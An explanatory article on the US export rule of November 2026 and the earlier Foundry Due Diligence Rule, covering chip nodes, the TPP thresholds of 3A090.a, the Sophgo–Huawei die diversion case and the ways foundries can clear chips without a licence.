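# The US export rule of November 2026 on foundry-made chips at 16/14 nm and below

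## What are chip nodes, foundries and export controls?

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes it harder for contract chipmakers to supply Chinese companies with chips from any process generation since the mid-2010s. By the next day TSMC of Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker, had ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, included the chipmaking provisions in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document deals mainly with Chinese companies' use of AI chips in data centres abroad.

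### Node names and FinFETs

A logic chip processes data, whereas a memory chip stores it. Its working part is a die, a piece of silicon that holds up to tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Chipmakers group their manufacturing processes into generations called nodes, each named with a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), such as 28 nm, 16 nm or 7 nm. A smaller number means a later process, which fits more transistors into each square millimetre and usually makes them faster or more energy-efficient.

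Decades ago the number roughly matched a real dimension, the length of the transistor's gate. Now it is a label. TSMC's own executives expected the smallest features at their 10 nm and 7 nm nodes to measure about 20 and 14 nm, as Design & Reuse reported. Two of Nvidia's older data-centre chips give another check. The P100, on TSMC's 16 nm process, has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, and its successor the V100, on 12 nm, has 21.1 billion on 815, by the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*. That works out at 25 million transistors per square millimetre against 26 million. If the names were lengths, the step from 16 to 12 would have raised the density by nearly 80 per cent. (US rules use the double name "16/14 nm" because TSMC called this generation 16 nm while Intel and Samsung called theirs 14 nm.)

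Most manufacturers changed the shape of the transistor at 16/14 nm. In the older planar design, current flows through a flat channel in the surface of the silicon, and a gate on top switches it on and off. As engineers shortened the channel, the gate lost some of its control, and current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate around three of its sides, which restores the control. Intel introduced the design at 22 nm. TSMC adopted it at 16 nm and began high-volume production in the third quarter of 2015, according to SemiWiki.

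According to TSMC figures reproduced in StatNano's *16FF+ (FinFET Plus)* (2016), the company's 16 nm process can run over 65 per cent faster than one of its 28 nm processes, or use 70 per cent less power, at about twice the density. TSMC kept the metal wiring from its planar 20 nm process and still got 40 per cent more speed, so most of the improvement over that process must have come from the new transistor.

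The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore uses the transistor's shape as well as the node number. Its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, known to lawyers as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, applies to logic chips at 16/14 nm or below and to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, whatever the manufacturer calls the process. For example, it covers a 22 nm FinFET chip but not a planar 28 nm chip.

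A decade on, 16 nm is an ordinary process used in everyday products. TSMC's *Power, Performance, Area (PPA) and Value Optimized* lists digital televisions, streaming dongles and set-top boxes as uses for 16 nm and its 12 nm offshoot. The intended uses in TSMC's 2016 annual report also include cheap and mid-range phones and internet-connected household devices. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, lists smartphone, television and automotive chips among those threatened by the new rule. Most AI chips have moved to more advanced processes, and the leading ones use 7 nm or smaller. According to TSMC's 2018 annual report, 7 nm has more than three times the logic density of 16 nm, with either 35 per cent more speed or 65 per cent less power.

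### From designer to customer

Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm design their processors and pay a foundry, such as TSMC or Samsung, to make them. Often another company, called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company), then assembles and tests the chips. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are two large OSATs. Some foundries, including TSMC, also do this work themselves.

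An imaginary company in Shenzhen designs and sells processors for televisions. Its engineers lay out the circuit with specialised software and send the design file to TSMC, which prints many copies of the design, called dies, onto each silicon wafer. TSMC then packages the dies itself or sends the wafers to an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), which cuts them up, mounts each die on a base with electrical contacts, seals it and tests it. The finished chips go to the company in Shenzhen or straight to the factory that builds the televisions.

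Export law applies to the shipments along this chain. If TSMC sends wafers from Taiwan to a packaging plant in China, TSMC is the exporter, although a shipment between two foreign countries is technically a "reexport" under US law. If TSMC hands the wafers to ASE inside Taiwan, that is an "in-country transfer", and ASE must make the next decision when the packaged chips leave for Shenzhen. The designer is the customer and has exported nothing. The Taiwanese companies that ship to it must classify the chips correctly.

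Packaging is a routine step for a television chip, but it determines much of an AI chip's performance. Advanced packaging places several dies side by side or on top of one another, with connections dense enough for them to work almost as one chip. Its best-known use is to put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers, right beside the processor. An AI processor has to fetch so much data that its arithmetic units sit idle without fast memory. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, has 40 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 1,555 gigabytes per second. BIS defines HBM as memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the package or stack. It has a separate control for HBM shipped on its own, which does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor.

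### Licences, lists and country groups

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting civilian goods and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military uses. They make up parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS can change them quickly by issuing an "interim final rule", which can take effect the day it is published, and taking comments afterwards. The November 2026 rule is an interim final rule, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

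BIS has long counted shipments of hardware and transfers of software code as exports, but it did not count remote use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS said that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the EAR. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap, which explains the rule's title.

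A licence is the government's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. Whether a company needs one depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. The company looks up the item in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. In the code 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful AI chips.

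The exporter looks up the destination's country group. Country Group D covers places that concern the US government: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. A country can belong to several of these at once. China, including Hong Kong, is in D:5, and the rules usually list Macau alongside that group. Since 19 November 2026, a 3A090.a chip has needed a licence for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for most shipments to five other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

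Because an address is easy to change, BIS also considers who the recipient is. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips bound for any company with its headquarters or "ultimate parent" (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) in D:5 or Macau. A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Europe, provided the seller finds out who owns the subsidiary.

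US export controls reach chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods that have never entered the United States. Suppose TSMC makes an AI processor in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. The processor is subject to the EAR if it meets two tests. First, it must be the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or be made in a factory where the plant itself or a major piece of equipment is the product of such technology or software. Second, it must be a type of product that the rule covers. The advanced computing version of the rule covers the AI chips in 3A090 and computers that contain them. Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule kept this version's worldwide scope, so a chip that meets both tests is subject to the EAR wherever it is going. Whether the shipment needs a licence then depends on country groups and parent companies.

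In practice, the first test excludes few chips, because chip factories everywhere depend on American etching, deposition and inspection machines, and most designers use American design software. BIS wrote in January 2025 that production of advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools. For a modern foundry, the argument is nearly always about the second test, which is whether the chip is a 3A090 chip.

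### Measuring a chip against 3A090.a

BIS answers that question with a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), a step that makes up most of a neural network's computation. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. TPP therefore equals the data sheet's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

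If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS counts the highest result. If it has several processing units, BIS adds their results together. Where a data sheet also gives a higher rate for "sparse" matrices, in which the hardware skips many of the zeros, BIS uses the lower rate for dense ones.

The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. BIS printed the full entry in a correction of February 2025 that carries the same title as the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip meets the 3A090.a thresholds if it has either

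- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

BIS lists no change to these figures in its summary of the November 2026 rule. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, and many gaming graphics cards qualify.

The density test is meant to catch small, efficient chips, which a buyer could install in larger numbers. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,800 is far below 4,800, but on a die of 300 square millimetres its density is 6.0, so it falls under 3A090.a. Its designer could avoid this by spreading the same performance over a larger die, but larger dies cost more and fail more often. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs about 811 square millimetres to stay below the density limit, which is close to the largest die that the printing equipment can expose at once. Even then, it would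 fall under 3A090.b, which covers data-centre chips with mid-range performance.

Nvidia's A100 makes a good worked example. NVIDIA (2020) gives a peak of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for dense matrices, and 624 trillion with sparsity. The dense figure is the one to use:

312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the product is again 4,992 (624 × 8). The die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. The A100 exceeds the first threshold by 4 per cent and the second by 2 per cent. Such thin margins suggest that BIS had this chip in mind. The same calculations for its two predecessors, using the V100's 16-bit rate from NVIDIA and the other figures from Tom's Hardware, give the following results.

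| Chip | TSMC process | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 nm | 21.2 | 339 | 610 | 0.56 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 125 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.45 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 |

Chips that meet a threshold require a licence, which is different from a ban. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, BIS considers applications to sell some chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China case by case. One of the strict conditions caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers for use in the United States.

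The P100 and V100 were Nvidia's best data-centre chips in their day. Both were made on processes of the 16 nm generation, and both fall well short of the 3A090.a thresholds. A television processor falls even further short. So a 16 nm process alone does not make a chip controlled. Packaging complicates this, because three dies with the V100's performance in one package have a combined TPP of 6,000, which is above the first threshold, even though the performance density is unchanged. A foundry that ships bare wafers may never see that package.

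A foundry also cannot easily work out the TPP of a single die. It knows which process it used and can measure the die's area, but the operations per second depend on the design. BIS noted in January 2025 that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The TPP figure normally comes from the customer, who may have a reason to understate it. To address this problem, BIS introduced a presumption that month. A foundry must treat an advanced logic chip as a 3A090.a data-centre chip unless the presumption is overcome through a permitted route.

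## How did US controls come to cover chips made at 16 and 14 nm?

The 16/14 nm line seems to have entered US export rules in October 2022, to decide which factories in China could receive American goods. BIS did not apply it to the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan until January 2025. Before then, BIS had restricted a company, then chips by their performance, then factory equipment. Each restriction left a way around it, and BIS wrote many of the later rules to close those gaps.

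### Huawei, 2020

Huawei is a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment that also designs processors, including the Ascend line of AI chips. In 2019 BIS put it on the Entity List, which names organisations that the US government regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send these organisations anything subject to the EAR. Most chips made in Taiwan were not subject to the EAR at the time, so TSMC could go on making Huawei's designs. In 2020 BIS closed this gap with a foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei and its affiliates. Since then, as Freifeld of Reuters explains, the listing has essentially barred Huawei from obtaining foreign-made chips produced with US technology, including TSMC's.

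Under the 2020 rule, the need for a licence depended on who took part in an order. TSMC needed one to fill Huawei's order for a processor, but not to fill an unlisted Chinese company's order for the same processor, unless it knew or had reason to know that the chip was meant for Huawei. The chip's computing power made no difference, and Nvidia could still sell its best AI chips to Chinese internet companies.

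Huawei could also turn to SMIC, China's largest foundry. In 2023 SMIC made the processor for a new Huawei phone at 7 nm. The phone led people in US national security circles to ask whether the controls on Huawei had stopped working, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### October 2022: powerful chips and advanced factories

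By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had extended its controls from one company to all of China. Its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, created the entry 3A090 for powerful AI chips. Anyone sending such a chip to China now needed a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also introduced the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule, which extended the control to AI chips made in Taiwan.

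The 16/14 nm limit appears in a different part of the rule, which covers factories. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary spare part, if the exporter knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory above a certain technical level. For logic chips, this includes factories that use non-planar transistors or a node of 16/14 nm or less, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022). For memory chips, it includes factories that make NAND flash, which stores files, with 128 layers or more, or DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nm or less.

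So the 16/14 nm line originally applied to factories. An American pump bound for a Chinese plant that made 14 nm logic chips needed a licence, whatever the pump was for and whoever bought the chips. TSMC needed no licence to supply a company in Shenzhen with a 16 nm television processor made in Taiwan.

BIS would presume denial of licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge applications for those owned by multinationals case by case, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). TSMC responded by obtaining a standing authorisation from the Commerce Department for its Nanjing plant to receive eligible American items without separate licences, according to its annual report for 2025. The authorisation expired in December 2025, and the plant now relies on an annual licence.

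BIS's stated reasons concern advanced chips in general and would equally support a line at 10 nm or 22 nm instead of 16/14 nm. BIS wrote that the speed and efficiency of advanced chips help with the heavy computation needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, so an exporter often cannot tell what a chip is for. With a technical threshold, the exporter does not have to find out.

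The threshold was most likely set at 16/14 nm because transistor design changed at that generation. Thompson Hine reads the threshold as covering FinFETs and their successors, gate-all-around transistors, and BIS used gate-all-around chips as its example of a technology with military value. Whatever a manufacturer calls its process, anyone can check whether the transistors have fins by cutting a chip open and looking at it under an electron microscope. The threshold also covers factories before they reach 7 nm, since a plant that makes 14 nm FinFETs already has much of the skill and machinery it needs to get there.

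BIS expected the chip controls to produce about 1,600 extra licence applications a year, and the controls on factories and toolmaking in China to produce 25.

### What the 2022 rule left open

Chip companies found one gap almost immediately. The original 3A090 covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore only had to slow the H100's interconnect to avoid the control. It developed the resulting chip, the H800, specifically for the Chinese market, according to written testimony to a House committee by Gregory Allen of CSIS.

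Another weakness was that the factory control treated each "facility" separately. SMIC joined two of its plants with a bridge that carries wafers between them on an automated overhead track, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The two buildings work as one continuous cleanroom. If an exporter regards one building as advanced and the other as ordinary, a machine bought for the ordinary one can end up being used for 7 nm production.

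A foundry outside China needed a licence only for chips above the performance limits, and it usually learned a chip's performance from the customer. BIS had considered this problem in 2022, when it published a model certificate that one company in a supply chain could use to assure the next about a product's status. It warned that the certificate alone was not a comprehensive check. BIS also required companies headquartered in China to get a licence before exporting certain technology for making 3A090 chips from China, if they had developed it with software subject to the EAR. It justified this requirement by citing past cases in which Chinese-designed chips had gone to the Chinese military, and it advised foreign recipients to consider asking whether the sender had a licence. Under these rules, a Chinese designer often needed US permission to send TSMC the plans for an AI chip. But applying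 the requirement depended on someone recognising that the plans were for an AI chip, and the designer was in the best position to do that.

### The repairs of 2023 and 2024

BIS issued two rules on the same day in October 2023. One addressed the H800 problem by introducing the tests of TPP and performance density now in 3A090.a, neither of which counts interconnect speed. It also extended the licence requirement for AI chips beyond China to the rest of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, because Chinese buyers could otherwise order through a third country. The other rule controlled more types of chipmaking equipment and extended these controls to Macau and all of D:5.

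The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had no separate control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese factories could also buy chipmaking tools made outside the United States, and Chinese toolmakers were trying to replace the American ones. BIS addressed all of this in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It put HBM and more equipment on the control list, and wrote new foreign direct product rules for tools made abroad with US technology or containing chips that depend on it.

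Exporters had complained that they could not tell which Chinese plants counted as advanced, and had asked BIS to name them. A companion rule named them by adding chipmakers and toolmakers to the Entity List. BIS also published eight new "red flags", warning signs that should prompt an exporter to examine a transaction more closely. In the same document, BIS says it had calibrated its controls since 2022 to restrict advanced-node production without disrupting global commercial supply chains much, and concedes that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

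The December package mostly covered what went into Chinese factories. Six weeks later, BIS issued a separate rule on the checks that foreign foundries made on their Chinese customers. By then, the need for it was widely understood in the industry.

### Sophgo and the Ascend 910B

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo was a TSMC customer in 2023 and 2024. It was not on the Entity List, so TSMC could accept its orders without a licence as long as the chips stayed below the 3A090 limits and were not meant for Huawei.

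In the autumn of 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, which Reuters described as the most advanced AI accelerator any Chinese company was mass-producing. The processor has several dies, and TechInsights found that TSMC had made one of them. Republic World's *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* (2024), a Reuters story of 26 October, cites two people who said the die matched a chip Sophgo had ordered.

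TSMC told the US government once it learned of the finding, about two weeks before the news came out, according to the Reuters account in The Edge Malaysia. It stopped shipments to the customer at about the same time. TSMC wrote more guardedly in its annual report that in October 2024 it had notified the US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted entity or built into that entity's product.

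Sophgo said in a statement that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. Clarke reported the statement in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* (2025). On 15 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was adding 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, describes Sophgo and others as acting "at the behest of Beijing" to further China's goal of making its own advanced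 chips, but does not mention the dies in the 910B.

#### How many chips?

Unnamed government officials told CSIS that TSMC had manufactured more than 2 million Ascend 910B logic dies and that Huawei had all of them. This is the lowest public estimate, published in March 2025 in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND think tank, put the number at nearly 3 million, according to techpartner.news' *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts it at more than 2.9 million.

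The only figure for Huawei's spending comes from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who estimated that the company bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, as reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Divided by 2.9 million dies, that is roughly $170 each.

None of these people has published TSMC's shipping records, and the two higher estimates are so close that they may share a source. SemiAnalysis also seems to have changed its view. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* put the volume at "thousands" of wafers and described it as fairly low compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei. Its later article said that SMIC had struggled to start production and that Huawei was relying on a "die bank" of foreign chips.

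If the later figures are right, the stockpile of dies was large. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascend processors shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, a newer model that uses two dies. These processors would have needed at most about 2.2 million dies, not counting losses in packaging. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have covered both years, with some left over.

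#### How did the dies reach Huawei?

The match between Sophgo's order and the die in Huawei's 910B is well reported, but Reuters could not determine how the chip got into the processor. Sophgo could have ordered the chips for Huawei from the start, resold them later, or sold them to an intermediary. Someone could also have passed on the dies without Sophgo's knowledge, though this is hard to reconcile with the fact that there were millions of them.

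American politicians and analysts mostly take the first view. *Moolenaar AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*, published by the House Select Committee on China in August 2026, calls Sophgo a front company through which Huawei obtained millions of dies. The number of dies supports this, since a designer with a real product of its own would not easily lose so many. But no court or public BIS decision seems to have established that Sophgo was a front.

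It is also unclear whether Sophgo was the only channel. TSMC has spoken of one type of chip from one customer, but CSIS wrote of Huawei "shell companies", and in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* SemiAnalysis named Bitmain and Sophgo along with "many other established Chinese design firms". If CSIS and SemiAnalysis are right, cutting off Sophgo dealt with only part of the problem.

### The investigation of TSMC

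The Commerce Department opened an investigation into TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025 unnamed sources told Reuters that it could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, and twice Patel's $500 million sales figure is $1 billion, so the sources may have had a similar figure in mind.

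A fine on that scale would be rare. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle with BIS over shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of hard disk drives to Huawei. The penalty was a little over a quarter of the sales. But there was political support for a tough response. At his Senate hearing in February 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, then the nominee to run BIS, called the reports about TSMC's chips "a huge concern" and asked for strong enforcement.

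There has been no public sign of a fine or settlement since. Wccftech's *Huawei Is Still Reportedly Sourcing Chips From TSMC for Its Ascend 910C* says TSMC was fined $1 billion, but this looks like a misreading of the Reuters story, which said only that TSMC "could face" such a fine. In its annual report published in 2026, TSMC says it has been cooperating with requests for information and documents since October 2024. It mentions no penalty in its account of the case, and warns investors that the authorities may yet find it in breach of export rules. The case therefore still seems to be open, or at least not publicly closed, more than two years after TSMC reported it.

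### The customer's word

TSMC argues in the same report that a foundry sees little of what happens to a chip after delivery and may be unable to verify its performance. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, blames "weak end customer checks". Better checks on Sophgo's business might have led TSMC to ask why Sophgo needed so many large dies, but they would not have revealed the design's TPP.

BIS concluded that a foundry could not rely on what a customer said about a design and should carry the risk itself. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said that with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule the government was "holding foundries accountable" for verifying that their chips did not go to restricted companies.

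BIS took the 16/14 nm threshold from its controls on Chinese factories and applied it to chips made by foundries anywhere. A foundry always knows which process it uses to make a chip, but it may not know the chip's total processing performance (TPP). The threshold is well above the 7 nm process used for the Sophgo chip and covered by the November order to TSMC. BIS may have set it there because several dies made on older processes can be packaged together into a controlled chip. Under the presumption, a foundry can no longer rely on an ordinary customer's word that a chip is not controlled.

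Morales reported in November 2026 that chipmakers "can no longer assume" a design's performance from the customer's specifications. BIS had held that position since January 2025.

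## How could a foundry clear a chip without a licence under the January 2025 rule?

BIS set out that position in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and which foundries had to follow from 31 January. In the same week, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. It never enforced that plan, and announced in May 2025 that it would not. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule stayed in force. BIS expected this rule to lead to only 375 extra licence applications a year, because a foundry had three ways to show that an ordinary chip was not a controlled AI chip.

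### The presumption

The rule covers "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) term for logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. BIS took its definition of the node from a chart in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast.

Under a note to control-list entry 3A090.a, a foundry or an OSAT that wants to export, reexport or transfer one of these chips must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that it is "designed or marketed for datacenters". Because of the second presumption, the foundry cannot use the exemption for gaming and other non-data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800.

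Only foundries and OSATs have to make this presumption. If the imaginary company in Shenzhen designs a television processor and has TSMC make it at 16 nm, TSMC must treat the processor as a data-centre AI chip until it can show otherwise. The company can classify the finished processors by their real performance when it ships them on.

If the foundry cannot overcome the presumption, it must meet every licence requirement for a 3A090.a chip. In January 2025 those requirements applied worldwide, including to transfers within a country, so TSMC had to overcome the presumption or meet the licence requirements before it could send a wafer to ASE elsewhere in Taiwan. (The original licence table mistakenly applied the requirement to everything in 3A090 except 3A090.a, and BIS corrected it in February.) The worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, so it was unclear how much of it still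 applied after May 2025. For chips going to China, or to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, the requirement was older and did not depend on that rule.

### Relying on the designer's figures

If the designer is "approved" or "authorized", a foundry may accept the designer's data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density. Figures below the 3A090.a thresholds overcome the presumption. The note requires both the designer's status and these figures, though some summaries of the rule, including one by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, mention only the status.

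The number of transistors does not matter on this route. An approved designer could order a chip with 100 billion transistors, and the foundry could ship it without a licence as long as the chip's stated performance was low enough.

#### Approved designers

BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Broadcom, Boeing and the payments company Block. Seven are based elsewhere: Infineon, MediaTek, Mitsubishi, Nokia, NXP, Realtek and Sony. A committee of US agencies chose them after reviewing their export control records, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion.

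Other designers can apply to join. An applicant must describe its ownership and any ties to governments or militaries, list the advanced chips it expects to design, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. An applicant that the committee turns down faces no new licence requirement and may apply again.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau are not eligible. BIS explained that such companies might come under significant pressure to give foundries false information to obtain restricted chips. So the Shenzhen company could not join the list, even if its data sheets were accurate.

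Approval also helps with chips that are in fact controlled. The licence exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies move AI chips between private firms outside D:5 and Macau for development, production or storage. For 3A090.a chips, the January rule limited the exception to chips from approved or authorized designers.

#### Authorized designers

Thirty-three companies are a small part of the chip industry, so BIS gave temporary standing to designers that it had not yet vetted. An authorized designer had to meet three conditions:

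- Its headquarters were in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and other members of international export control regimes.
- It was not located in D:5 or Macau and had no ultimate parent there.
- It agreed to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry would report to BIS.

BIS wrote that these places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenues. Most customers could therefore carry on without a licence, but with more paperwork. A designer in Singapore, which is in neither country group, could not become authorized but could apply for approval.

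The foundry must report on its authorized designers every quarter, giving each designer's name, a contact, the products and the quantities sold. It must also complete a form with 21 questions about the customer. These include whether the customer lacks a website, has a phone number from a different country than its address, or has any company in its ownership chain with headquarters in D:5 or Macau. They also cover whether the customer is ordering more chips than its size would suggest and whether it is paying above the market price. If the foundry answers yes to a question and cannot explain the answer, it has a red flag and must investigate before going ahead.

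#### The deadline and the 180 days

BIS originally meant this automatic standing to end on 13 April 2026. After that, a designer would count as authorized only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying.

Six days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it to 31 December 2026. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) says that designers needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers. The 180-day period did not change, and BIS mentions no new date in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

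Under the legal text, the 180 days run from the application, so a designer that applied in June 2026 and is still waiting at the new year would lose its standing at once, while one that applied on 31 December would keep it until 29 June 2027. BIS probably did not intend to reward late applicants. Its introduction to the April rule can be read as starting the 180 days at the deadline instead.

### Counting the transistors in the package

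For any other designer, including a Chinese one, the foundry needed a transistor count. There were two routes, depending on who packaged the chip.

If the foundry packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, it could attest to the number of transistors in the final package. BIS reasoned that such a foundry knows exactly what goes into the package and does not have to rely on the customer.

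An approved OSAT that packaged the chip could make the same attestation. BIS named 24 companies, including the packaging specialists ASE and Amkor. The list also includes TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC, which are better known as chipmakers. To choose the companies, BIS looked for packagers already working on advanced logic chips, left out those with headquarters in D:5 or Macau, and vetted the rest case by case.

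Under both routes, the transistor count must be below 30 billion, with higher limits in later years for packages that contain no high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Year in which the shipment is completed | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No separate figure |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

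The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, the limit for a package without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027, falls back to 30 billion in 2028 and then rises to 40 billion. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years. There is another mistake later in the same note, under which foundries must presume that chips *below* the limits are controlled. In its introduction to the rule, BIS says the presumption applies to chips above them. The February correction reprinted both passages unchanged.

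Until 2027, the limit of 30 billion transistors is the same for packages with and without HBM. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) can mislead on this point, because it describes the rule as focused on chips that have more than 30 billion transistors and are packaged with HBM.

#### How to count

The count is the sum for all the advanced logic dies in the package. Memory dies and planar logic dies are left out. For each die, the foundry or OSAT can use a quick estimate:

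approximate transistor count = highest transistor density of the process × die area

This usually overestimates the number, because few real designs use all the space as tightly as the process allows. If the result is still below the limit, no further check is needed. In a close case, the company can use design software to estimate the number from the customer's design file, if their contract allows it.

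Suppose the Shenzhen company's television processor measures 100 square millimetres. At about 25 million transistors per square millimetre, it has about 2.5 billion transistors, a twelfth of the limit. TSMC can package it in Taiwan, attest to the count and ship it to Shenzhen without a licence. TSMC can also send the wafers to ASE and rely on ASE's attestation. But if the Shenzhen company wants to use a packaging plant in China that is not on the approved list, TSMC needs a licence, even for a chip this small. The main effect of the January rule on an ordinary Chinese chip designer was therefore to limit its choice of packager.

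#### Complaints from the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, since they were unlikely to be used to train AI. On a 16 nm process, the exemption would have covered dies of up to about 400 square millimetres, far larger than a typical television or phone processor. To address the objection that someone might combine several small dies, the association offered to exclude chips with HBM or fast connections between dies from the exemption.

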